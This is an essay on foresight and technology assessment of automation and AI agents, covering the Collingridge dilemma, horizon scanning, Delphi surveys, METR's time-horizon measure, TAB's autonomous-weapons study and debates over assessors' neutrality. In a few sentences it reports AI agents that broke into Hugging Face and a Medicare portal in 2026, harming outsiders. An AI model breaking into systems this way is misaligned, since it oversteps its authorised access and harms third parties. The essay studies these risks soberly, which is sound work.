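The freedom to travel often favours full automation. A man who can't drive because of a disability could use a fully automated car to get to work or visit friends. Partial automation would do little for him, since he is unlikely to be able to take over in an emergency. Other passengers would gain time to read or rest. But for people who love driving, it is itself part of a good life, and full automation could take that away from them.

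An automated aid can both increase and reduce the same person's autonomy. *Beyond Omakase* (2025), a study of navigation robots for blind people, reports that letting the robot take full control can help in unfamiliar places. But if users have no control over it, they may have to depend on other people when it fails. The study concludes from earlier research that no single degree of robot autonomy is best in every situation.

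A car with both a steering wheel and a fully automated mode would remove some of the conflict, since each owner could choose whether to drive. But it wouldn't settle what the car should do when a crash is unavoidable. If each owner chose whom her car should protect, cyclists and pedestrians would bear risks they had no say in. Santoni de Sio and Fossa therefore think there is a case for giving a parliament or government the final authority over such choices. Each driver would then have less control over her own car, but everyone who uses the road would have some influence over the rules.

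That influence also depends on which questions officials ask the public. Santoni de Sio and Fossa recall David Collingridge's example of road planners who asked citizens which route a new road should take, but not whether they needed the road. A council could make the same mistake by asking tenants only how many errors would be as bad as a refusal by machine, when tenants might prefer simpler forms and more caseworkers to any of the three arrangements.

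## How foresight studies the trend

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge describes a predicament now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what they should change. By the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. For example, a council that asks its tenants what they want before it buys any software can still choose freely, but nobody yet knows how the software will affect the office. Ten years later the effects are clear, but the caseworkers who could decide claims by hand have gone.

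His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to alter how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the polluted air or the lead in petrol. Today the harm is obvious, and so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

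1. People can try to control a technology early, by predicting its effects, or late, by reacting to the effects as they appear.
2. Early control fails because the predictions are unreliable.
3. Late control fails because the technology has become too rigid.
4. Either way, the attempt fails.

The dilemma makes looking ahead part of the ethical question. When an office has to decide while it knows little, how well it decides depends partly on what it tried to find out. An official who says in 2036 that nobody could have known has a poor excuse if she would have learned of the danger from a month's study in 2026.

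Collingridge had little faith in prediction. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover quickly and correct easily, a property he called corrigibility. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his other remedies, such as keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The benefit office could follow this advice by licensing its software for two years at a time and running one branch without it.

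Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that nobody can say how much to buy without predicting how bad the mistakes will be. Suppose a fallback costs the office 300,000 euros a year, and a serious failure without one would cost 6 million. The fallback pays for itself only if the chance of such a failure is above 5 per cent a year. Even if the office follows Collingridge, it therefore needs at least a rough forecast. Croy argues that with most technologies, people are neither totally ignorant nor informed too late, so they can often predict something useful.

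Foresight works in this middle ground. It is the systematic study of possible futures to inform present decisions, and its practitioners mostly explore what could happen without trying to predict what will.

### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is an organised search for early signs of change. The Austrian parliament commissions one from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA), whose briefing on AI and jobs warned of deskilling, and a partner institute in Karlsruhe. Fischer, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* ("Foresight and technology assessment"), describe the procedure:

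1. The team reads journals, conference papers, trend reports and databases of earlier studies. It also uses AI-assisted software to look for trends in large collections of text.
2. Researchers from several disciplines cut the resulting list to developments that may call for political action, either because they could do harm or because they deserve support.
3. They compare what is left with parliament's expected agenda for the next 6 to 18 months.
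4. A workshop picks six topics, and the team researches each in depth.

The team considers a development relevant if it could shape society over roughly the next decade, has some connection with Austria (such as local expertise or a local problem), and matters to parliament's work, preferably to several committees at once. In May 2026 the six topics included quantum sensors and crowded satellite orbits as well as AI and jobs.

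A year earlier, the same process had produced ITA's briefing on AI agents, *KI-Agenten* (2025), which identified four main problems. Agents inherit the unreliability of the language models they run on, and a false statement does more damage once a machine acts on it. They need access to calendars, emails and payment details. A user can't easily tell whether an agent has booked the cheapest flight or one from a company that does business with the agent's maker. It was also unclear who pays for a purchase the user never intended. ITA thought that agents in general would probably not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and recommended continuous monitoring, starting with a short study.

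The briefing's remarks about capability became outdated fastest. It called logical reasoning a weakness of generative AI and cited a test on mathematics olympiad problems. Sixteen months later, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The briefing's questions about incentives and unintended purchases remain more relevant. But most of the harms it describes fall on the agent's own user, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal in 2026 harmed outsiders.

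Some gaps come from the method. The Austrian team can't afford its own patent analyses or large surveys, so it depends on published work, including trend lists from consultancies such as Gartner and Deloitte. It also gives weight to whether a scientific or public debate has begun. Fischer and colleagues look for new uses of old technology and for problems that public authorities haven't noticed, but such a scan could easily miss a benefit office that changes an internal rule so that its software's recommendation becomes the decision, because no consultancy will list such a change.

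### Canvassing experts

Researchers can also ask experts what they expect. In the summer of 2022, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and Elon University asked whether, by 2035, AI systems would let people "easily be in control of most tech-aided decision-making" relevant to their lives. According to Pew's *The Future of Human Agency*, they emailed more than 10,000 experts and interested members of the public, and 540 replied. Of these, 56 per cent answered no and 44 per cent yes.

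The 56 per cent is a share of respondents, not the probability that people will lose control. Respondents could only choose yes or no, so someone who was almost certain counted the same as someone who was barely leaning. The 44 per cent also include people who only hoped for the better outcome. The answer would be hard to check in 2035, because "easily" and "most" have no agreed measure.

The sample is also a problem because people chose whether to take part. Suppose half of 10,000 experts are pessimistic, and 6 per cent of the pessimists reply but only 4.7 per cent of the others. Then 56 per cent of the replies will be pessimistic. Pew Research Center warns that the results describe only the people who answered. Nearly three quarters of those who gave their location lived in North America.

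A random sample would remove this fault. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 5,410 American adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. Such a survey can show fairly accurately what Americans think, but it can't show what will happen, because a whole population can be wrong about 2035.

The canvass is more useful for its written answers than for its yes-or-no tally. Elon University's *The Future of Human Agency* (2023) groups them by theme. Pessimists thought that powerful companies and governments had little reason to give people control, that people would trade it for convenience, and that the systems were too complex for ordinary users to direct. Optimists expected regulation, better design and customers' demands to protect people's control. J. Nathan Matias of Cornell University rejected the terms of the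 question. He expected people in 2035 to ask "which humans are in control", and whether those humans answer for failures. This is the institutional view, which a yes-or-no tally cannot record.

A Delphi survey collects forecasts from a panel of experts over several rounds. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s, and Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) applied it to six subjects, including automation. The organisers ask precise questions, such as in what year more than half of the EU's housing benefit refusals will take effect without a person's approval. Each panel member answers anonymously and gives reasons. The organisers then send everyone the median answer, the spread and the main arguments, and members may revise their estimates. The survey ends when the answers change little from one round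 to the next.

Anonymity in a Delphi panel keeps a famous professor from silencing the rest, and a member who knows of a new law can correct the others. A canvass asks only once, so its respondents can't correct each other. But like a canvass, a Delphi panel isn't a random sample, and its members may come to agree because they are tired of being outliers. If their estimates narrow from 2030–2050 to 2036–2040, the members agree more closely, but nobody can start to check whether they are more accurate until 2036.

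### Scenarios and backcasting

A scenario is a coherent account of one way things could go. Foresight teams usually write several, so they can identify fragile plans that work in only one of them. In backcasting, people usually describe a future they want and then work backwards to the steps that would lead there.

The European Parliament used both for robots. Its Legal Affairs Committee was considering new rules on civil liability and asked the Parliament's technology assessment panel, STOA, for a study. *How will robots change our lives* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016) describes the process. Researchers first scanned technical trends in seven areas, including healthcare, farming, transport and security. Engineers and social scientists then discussed possible effects and wrote exploratory scenarios, reaching to 2050, of futures that people might want or fear. In the last phase,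 called "legal backcasting", the team worked back from the concerns in these scenarios to the laws that the Parliament might have to change and the committees responsible for them.

One question in the study was who would be responsible if a driverless car had an accident while taking an unaccompanied child to school. A backcast from this scenario might begin with the parents' claim for compensation. They have no driver to sue, so they need a claim against the manufacturer. If the fault lies in the software, the law has to treat software as a product, which the EU's 1985 directive on product liability didn't clearly do. The committee in charge of that directive can therefore examine whether it should cover software long before children travel alone in driverless cars.

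The European Parliament cited the study in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), though that doesn't prove the scenarios changed anyone's vote. Early warning matters because the law can take years to change. The new Product Liability Directive, which settled the point about software, covers only products sold from December 2026, a decade after the study.

Scenario writers can also focus on the wrong things, even when they work carefully. The 2016 study covered "cyber-physical" systems, meaning networks of computers, robots and AI that interact with the physical world. Neither software that refuses a housing claim nor an agent that answers letters moves physical objects, so both fall at the edge of that definition or outside it. Genus and Stirling describe a related bias in innovation policy, in which people start from a technology that already has backers and look for problems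 it might solve. A team that started from tenants' problems might write a scenario with simpler benefit rules and no new software.

### Measuring the trend

All these methods need some idea of how fast machine autonomy is growing, but the available figures measure different things. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, estimates how long a task an AI model can complete. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's "time horizon" and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

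chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the model's chance of success is one half. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

A model with a horizon of 214 minutes fails half of the tasks of that length, a rate no benefit office could accept, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can leave the model alone for three and a half hours. The speed of the trend depends on the starting year. Since 2024 the horizon had doubled every 89 days, while over the whole series from 2019 it had doubled about every 196 days. At the faster rate the horizon grows about seventeenfold in a year, and at the slower rate less than fourfold. By May 2026 the best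 models had reached the end of the scale, and METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

METR measures a model's capability, or what it can do when someone lets it try. Its autonomy in use also depends on what people hand over to it. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an index closer to measuring autonomy in use in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. The company estimated that Claude, working under human supervision, "led" less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

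This index has different weaknesses. Anthropic rated its own work and acknowledges using its own models to do so. A company may want to report a high figure to help sell its AI or to support a case for stricter rules. A small change in the definition of "leads" could also reclassify many projects. Even an accurate share can mislead, depending on how the company counts projects. Suppose people lead 99 projects and Claude leads one. If Claude then starts 34 more that nobody would otherwise have attempted, its share rises from 1 to 26 per cent, though people still lead all 99.

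The two measures can also diverge, since a model's horizon may double while a cautious office still uses it only to sort claims. Neither measure shows whether people could still step in. Figures on human review, such as the falling share of code changes that colleagues reviewed at one company, come closer to showing this. For the benefit office, the most informative figure to track might be the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch each year.

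### When values change too

Forecasters usually assume that technology will change but people's values will not. *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2010) argues that this is incomplete, because new technology also changes what people consider right. It proposes writing techno-moral scenarios. The writer first describes present moral views on a practice and how they arose, then introduces the technology and works out what people would argue about, and finally considers how they might settle the argument. The writer can repeat the last two steps to carry the scenario further. The paper's example concerns biomedical nanotechnology and the rules for experiments on human beings.

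A scenario for the benefit office could start from today's common feeling that a person should consider any refusal of benefits. In the scenario, software takes over these decisions. Some tenants complain that nobody listened to them, but others find they like the change because strangers no longer read about their daughter's illness. If the second group grows, people in 2045 may feel that a caseworker who opens their file is invading their privacy, and may see the right to a human decision as outdated.

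In *Axiological Futurism*, Danaher wants to study changes in values systematically by mapping the range of values that future societies might hold and how they might come to hold them. ("Axiological" means concerned with what is good or bad.) He points out that most societies once treated slaves and women as morally inferior, and that few people now defend this. Yet many writers on the risks of AI and climate change imagine enormous changes in technology or the environment but hardly any in values.

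Critics can say that nobody can predict values. Danaher replies that he wants to map possibilities so that people can plan for them, not make precise forecasts. This is fair, but a map that includes every possible value could never be wrong, so it helps only if it shows what would make some possibilities more likely than others. He also considers the objection that we can't think beyond our own morality. He answers that historians manage to understand worldviews they don't share. A third worry is that describing a future without privacy, for example, may help bring it about. Danaher admits this and adds that it applies to all studies of the future.

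A harder problem is whose values should count when someone in 2026 judges the office of 2045, since values may change in between. Tenants in 2045 may have lost something important by today's values but nothing by their own. Relying on today's values seems parochial, since many people in 1800 would have condemned our society for letting women vote. But relying on future values makes approval too easy, because the software will have helped to form the values used to judge it. An office could also justify almost anything by waiting until people got used to it.

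One reply is that people deciding now can only use the values they have, though they can hold them with some modesty. Danaher adds that even people sure of today's values should study how those values might change, if only to protect them. This is true, but it doesn't help us much to judge a scenario in which people are content with something we dislike.

Another reply is to ask how the values changed. If tenants have dealt with both caseworkers and software and prefer the software, their approval is good evidence. It is weaker evidence if they have never met a caseworker, or if the supplier spent ten years advertising to them. This test also relies on a present-day value, that people should choose freely and knowing the alternatives, but that value is hard to do without. Anyone who claims that the new outlook is an improvement has to compare it with the old one, and people who have known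 only one are badly placed to do so.

Collingridge's advice suggests a third reply, which is to leave the choice open for the people who will live with it. If the office keeps one branch where caseworkers decide, the tenants of 2045 can compare it with the automated branches and change course in either direction. Croy's question about cost also applies here, because the council would pay every year for an option its successors may not want. The policy isn't neutral either, since it ranks people's power to decide for themselves above the money the council could save. Someone who expects values to change has good reason to accept that ranking, because she can't know which of her other judgements the tenants of 2045 will share.

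## How technology assessment judges the trend

A council can use scenarios and surveys to explore what its software might lead to, but someone still has to judge whether those effects would be good or bad. In technology assessment (TA), people both study a technology's consequences for society and evaluate them, usually to advise a parliament or the public.

### From Washington to Berlin

The US Congress created the first technology assessment (TA) body, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972 because it wanted its own expert advice. In *Technology Assessment and Ethics of Technology?*, Grunwald and Frigo (2026) write that TA arose in response to practical needs, without a theory to guide it. The text is an interview in which Giovanni Frigo questions Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who has headed the German parliament's TA office since 2002.

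Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, but by then several European parliaments had their own offices. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs the German one, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB), which opened in 1990. Politicians choose TAB's topics, but its contract guarantees the researchers' independence once a study begins. The committee that supervises TAB needs a consensus among the party groups to set the agenda, commission a project or approve the results. This makes it hard for a majority to order a report that suits it, but it may also let one party keep an awkward question off the agenda.

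TAB gives parliament alternatives with their likely effects and leaves the choice to members of parliament. Grunwald compares this to drawing a map, which travellers can use to compare routes while deciding for themselves where to go.

### The usual steps

Methods differ, but a TA study usually involves five steps. The council could apply them to the benefit office:

1. Frame the question. "Should software refuse claims?" leads to a narrower study than "How can tenants get correct decisions sooner?", because only the second question covers hiring more caseworkers.
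2. Describe the technology, including what it can do and how staff would use it.
3. Estimate the consequences for everyone affected, including those nobody intends.
4. Evaluate these consequences by criteria such as accuracy, dignity and cost.
5. Set out options, with the arguments for and against each.

Grunwald describes the results of such a study as chains of "if" and "then". In the earlier example with 100,000 claims, having caseworkers review the software's refusals prevented 400 wrongful refusals but added 570 undeserved payments. An assessor could therefore write that if the council considers a wrongful refusal more than about 1.4 times as bad as an undeserved payment, then it has reason to introduce the review. Researchers are responsible for the arithmetic behind this statement, while elected councillors decide whether the "if" holds.

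### TAB's study of autonomous weapons

In October 2020, TAB published *Autonome Waffensysteme* ("Autonomous weapon systems"; Grünwald and Kehl, 2020), a study commissioned by the Bundestag's Committee on Education, Research and Technology Assessment. It covers the technology, its likely military uses, security, law, ethics and arms control. (Reinhard Grünwald is not the Armin Grunwald who heads TAB.) TAB's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2020) is a short English summary.

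States often assume that the definition of an autonomous weapon will determine which weapons a treaty restricts, so they tend to favour definitions that serve their interests. Grünwald and Kehl avoided this dispute by loosely describing an autonomous weapon as one that carries out missions with little or no outside human control and can respond purposefully to unforeseen events in a complex, changing environment. They left open whether any particular weapon would meet a stricter definition.

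TAB explains why two other meanings of "autonomous" would not have helped. In Kant's sense, the word would apply only to a weapon capable of moral judgement, which may never exist. If it meant merely acting without constant supervision, it would apply even to a landmine. According to Grünwald and Kehl, no weapon was fully autonomous in 2020, but some came close. The Israeli Harpy drone, for example, searches an area for radar signals by itself and dives into their source.

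TAB assessed autonomous weapons against humanitarian law, which requires, among other things, that attackers choose the means that harm civilians least. It thought machines might one day identify people and objects reliably, but considered this far from sufficient, because whether someone is a lawful target also depends on the situation and the person's intentions. A wounded soldier may use his voice, face or movements to show that he wants to surrender, and TAB doubted that a machine would understand such signals in the foreseeable future.

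TAB reports the ethical argument that machines don't get tired, panic or take revenge, and don't need to shoot early to protect themselves. It also reports the opposing argument from dignity.

Comparing one weapon with one soldier would miss the security risks, because two armies' systems could each obey the law and still lead their countries into war. A government that can send machines instead of soldiers may use force more readily, although TAB points out that this applies mainly to weak opponents, since a strong one could retaliate. In a crisis, autonomous reconnaissance could give leaders more information and more time to think, but very fast weapons could start an escalation that nobody intended. Even the fear that such weapons might find and destroy a country's nuclear missiles could undermine deterrence.

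Grünwald and Kehl examine three approaches to regulation: measures to build confidence between states, export controls, and binding rules or a ban. They group the options for action into those that make full use of the UN convention on conventional weapons and those that go beyond it. TAB expected the convention's consensus rule to slow any agreement, and so far it has.

TAB's role was to advise parliament without choosing for it, but value judgements entered the study at several points. Its central question is whether it can be right to delegate decisions about life and death to machines. Someone who thinks these decisions should go to whoever or whatever makes them better would have first asked which weapons kill fewer civilians. The study's description of autonomous weapons excludes simple devices such as landmines, although nobody considers a landmine's victim as a person either. TAB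 also notes that Germany and many other democracies regard human dignity as especially worthy of protection. This is a natural starting point for a German parliament, but TAB says nothing similar about the lives that more precise weapons might save.

TAB makes its clearest value judgement at the end of the summary, where it warns that the opportunity to limit these weapons is gradually closing and that states urgently need to act. This takes a side against states that argued people knew too little about autonomous weapons to regulate them, though TAB may well have been right to disagree.

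### The project on AI agents

On 24 June 2026, the Bundestag's research committee approved a TAB project on the potential and risks of AI agents. According to TAB, the committee chose three full projects and nine shorter studies from around fifty topics proposed by party groups and specialist committees. They will run one after another until the end of 2027. As of 1 July, TAB had no findings to report. It was still preparing to invite bids for outside expert reports and expected the first projects to begin later in the year.

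The attack on Hugging Face began less than three weeks after the committee's vote, so TAB has good reason to consider harm to outsiders as well as to an agent's own user. TAB's findings could become outdated as quickly as the Austrian briefing's remarks about capability did. Grunwald admits that careful assessment takes time, and that if development keeps accelerating, assessment might always come too late. TAB could reduce this risk by concentrating on questions that stay relevant for longer, such as who must be able to stop an agent and who pays when it harms an outsider.

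### Where assessors get their values

Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed a checklist in *The case for ethical technology assessment* (2006). Its nine headings include privacy, sustainability, justice, and "control, influence and power". When the benefit office's software starts to decide claims, an assessor would record under that last heading that power passes from caseworkers to the people who set the threshold for refusal. In *Making the invisible visible* (2019), Lucivero, Delvenne and van Oudheusden count this approach among those that stay open to several moral outlooks instead of applying one theory. A checklist makes it harder to forget power, but it doesn't show how to weigh power against accuracy, and a hurried assessor can tick the heading without asking any caseworkers.

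Participatory TA involves the people affected, for example through a consensus conference, where lay people question experts and write a joint verdict. Lucivero and colleagues identify two reasons for participation. It may lead to better decisions, and it may be valuable in itself because it gives people a say in what affects them.

In practice, organisers often ask citizens about values but don't invite them to question how experts selected the facts. Tenants might discuss whether they would mind being refused by software without learning that the supplier's error rate leaves out people who never appealed. The choice of participants matters too. Lucivero and colleagues report that in some workshops for organised interest groups, participants talked mostly about start-up firms and regulation. Lay people did discuss whether a technology would contribute to a good life, but their points rarely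 became plans for action.

A council short of money might ask a language model for the assessment instead. Grunwald welcomes AI as a tool for analysing data, but he argues that a chatbot's answer is only a simulation of TA. His argument that AI can only extend patterns from past data is weak, since human assessors also have only past data. His argument from participation is stronger. A model can write what a tenant might say, but this gives no tenant the chance to object, and nobody can trace how the model produced its assessment.

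Constructive TA and value-sensitive design are both used while developers can still change the product. In constructive TA, developers discuss the product's likely effects with users and other groups. In value-sensitive design, they turn chosen values into technical requirements, so the benefit office's supplier might have to make the software give a reason for every refusal and provide a quick way to reverse it. Grunwald supports such work but doubts that good design can determine how people will later use a product. The benefit office, for example, let its software decide claims by changing a rule, not the program. He also warns that assessors who work closely with developers may lose their independence, and that a company might suppress unwelcome findings or remove the assessors from the project.

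Manzeschke and Assadi (2026), in *ADMIRE*, present a new tool for the design stage. ADMIRE is a guided workshop that helps developers notice what they take for granted about people and machines. It uses the "use-case diagram", a standard drawing in software engineering that shows who does what with a system. The steps can vary, but a workshop runs roughly like this:

1. Developers describe the relation between person and machine, including how much control the person hands over. She might only use it as a tool, or delegate operational or even strategic control to it.
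2. They write a scenario for its use and draw the diagram.
3. They identify the roles in the diagram, and what each role assumes about people's abilities, weaknesses and needs.
4. They work out which norms and values these assumptions express, and ask whether this is how they want to see people.

The benefit office's supplier might draw a diagram in which the caseworker's only action is "confirm". If asked how they expect her to react when the software is wrong, the developers would have to admit they had assumed she would notice. They might then realise that the diagram gives her no way to phone the tenant.

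Manzeschke and Assadi tested the tool in four settings. Two teams still had design decisions to make, one starting from scratch and the other close to launch, while two wanted to re-examine past decisions. Software engineers understood the diagram at once, but non-engineers needed more help. The tool's creators conclude that it works in different settings, though they call their experience limited. They report no comparison with teams that did without the workshop, so it is unclear whether it led to better products. ADMIRE also deliberately describes assumptions without prescribing values, so the supplier could discover that it treats caseworkers as rubber stamps and decide to continue.

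Hermeneutic TA (from the Greek for "interpret") examines what people mean when they talk about a future technology. In *The Futures Circle*, Mehnert (2024) explains that such talk often takes the form "if we build this, then that will follow". One of his examples is that if countries build autonomous weapons, someone might hack them and turn them against citizens. Practitioners of hermeneutic TA ask who tells this story, which hopes or fears it expresses and what it takes for granted, rather than how likely it is to come true.

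The method suits promises about "autonomous" machines because the word suggests an agent with a will of its own. Mehnert cites Richard Barbrook's account of early computing, in which people imagined machines about to become conscious while governments used computers to build weapons. Grunwald similarly complains that fears of "domination by AI" distract from the companies that shape the systems and profit from them. If a supplier offers the benefit office an "autonomous caseworker", an assessor would ask what the supplier thinks a caseworker does, and whether its brochure presents caseworkers only as a cost. The assessor's findings would help the council understand the offer, but the council would still need other evidence to decide whether to buy.

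| Form | Question | Source of values | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary TA | What could parliament do? | Law, public debate and the researchers' criteria | Report with options | Values can hide in the framing |
| Ethical checklist | Which moral issues might we overlook? | A list that ethicists drew up | List of issues | Gives no order of priority |
| Participatory TA | What do affected people want? | Citizens and interest groups | Joint verdict or record of views | Organisers choose the people and the facts |
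| Constructive TA and value-sensitive design | How should we build it? | Developers, users and chosen principles | Changes to the design | Cannot fix how people later use it |
| Hermeneutic TA | What do people mean by their promises and fears? | Values found in the talk itself | Critical interpretation | Leaves the decision open |

### The dispute over neutrality

In 1999 Armin Grunwald argued that ethics and technology assessment (TA) each lacked what the other had. Ethicists knew too little about how engineers develop technology and how governments make decisions, so their advice was hard to use. TA researchers knew a great deal about both, but had no explicit norms for judging what they found.

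In *Technology assessment*, Grunwald explains that anyone who wants to influence a technology needs to know the situation, the available means and the goal. A philosopher can't work out how many minutes a caseworker needs for each file just from knowing that the office should respect its tenants, and a statistician can't work out which errors are worse from the error rates alone. Grunwald thinks the two fields have since moved closer together, and that technology assessment researchers now broadly agree that they must deal with values openly. They still disagree about how far an adviser may go in judging.

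Grunwald wants TA to act as an "honest broker" that widens the choice of options and explains their consequences but doesn't choose among them. The main argument is democratic, since voters can remove a member of parliament who values dignity too little or too much, but not a researcher in Karlsruhe. Restraint also helps parties that disagree about values to use the same report. And offering alternatives can itself challenge the powerful, for instance when a minister says there is no other way to cut the backlog of claims.

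Lucivero and colleagues reply that an assessment can't be neutral, because evaluating something means judging it by some standard. They find two kinds of hidden norms. One is in TA's overall aim, since many practitioners believe that including more people and viewpoints produces better decisions. The other is in the details of a study, such as whom the organisers invite, which experts they trust and which worries they consider serious. For example, citizens' unease about "unnatural" food tends to count for less than measurable effects. Assessors could likewise overlook a tenant's feeling that nobody listened to her.

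Grunwald (2026), in *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie* ("Technology assessment meets anthropology"), finds a mostly unstated ideal in technology assessment (TA), that people should keep steering technology and are in principle able to do so. He also accepts that TA rests on values, and names democracy, human rights and sustainability. He says that if a dictator commissioned a careful study of surveillance technology to make sure that his opponents couldn't misuse it, the study would not be TA.

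Technology assessment is therefore not neutral about human control in general. Its ideal is that people set the direction together, which doesn't require a caseworker to approve each refusal. Someone who wants individual claims handled by whichever decides better, a person or a machine, can share this ideal because she also wants people to choose the goals. She would have reason to object only if an assessor treated every automated decision as a loss of control without saying so.

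Declaring values lets readers allow for them. If TAB had written that it gave dignity special weight because the German constitution does, a member of parliament who disagreed would know which conclusions to question. But opponents can also dismiss a report that declares its values as partisan. Leaving values unstated doesn't reliably protect an assessment office either, since Congress closed OTA even though it also gave options instead of recommendations.

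An office can combine most of both approaches by declaring the values that shaped its questions and leaving the final choice to parliament. Lucivero and colleagues recommend opening the process to discussion, including the rules of debate and the biases of those who run it. This would improve an honest broker's work without making her a judge. She would still have influence, because a report that carefully states every condition can still omit the option of hiring more caseworkers. Outsiders therefore need a chance to add options before the study is complete.

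Dependence on funders can also narrow the list of options. Grunwald acknowledges that TA offices depend on the institutions they advise, and that researchers may censor themselves for fear of losing funding. His institute in Karlsruhe refuses to become dependent on private companies, and he advises colleagues to turn down a doubtful project early instead of hoping to improve it later.

### Whether assessment changes decisions

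Grunwald's main example of influence is TAB's study of a long power cut, which he says had an effect before TAB published any results. He takes this as evidence that choosing a topic can itself matter. But he heads TAB, and he doesn't compare what parliament did with what it would have done without the study. Citations, such as the European Parliament's citation of its own robot study, are only slightly better evidence of influence.

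TA also has little legal force. In many countries, developers can't get permission for a large dam or power plant without an environmental impact assessment. General TA never gained this status. The main exception is the assessment of medical treatments in some countries. A parliament that commissions a study of AI agents is free to ignore it.

Grunwald's answer assumes that arguments sometimes change minds, though he concedes that power and lobbying count for a lot. TAB could test this assumption by asking a committee's members which option they favour and why, giving the study to a randomly chosen half of them a month before the rest, and then asking everyone again. With only a few dozen members, the test would detect only a large effect, but it would still be better evidence than the office's own opinion of its influence.
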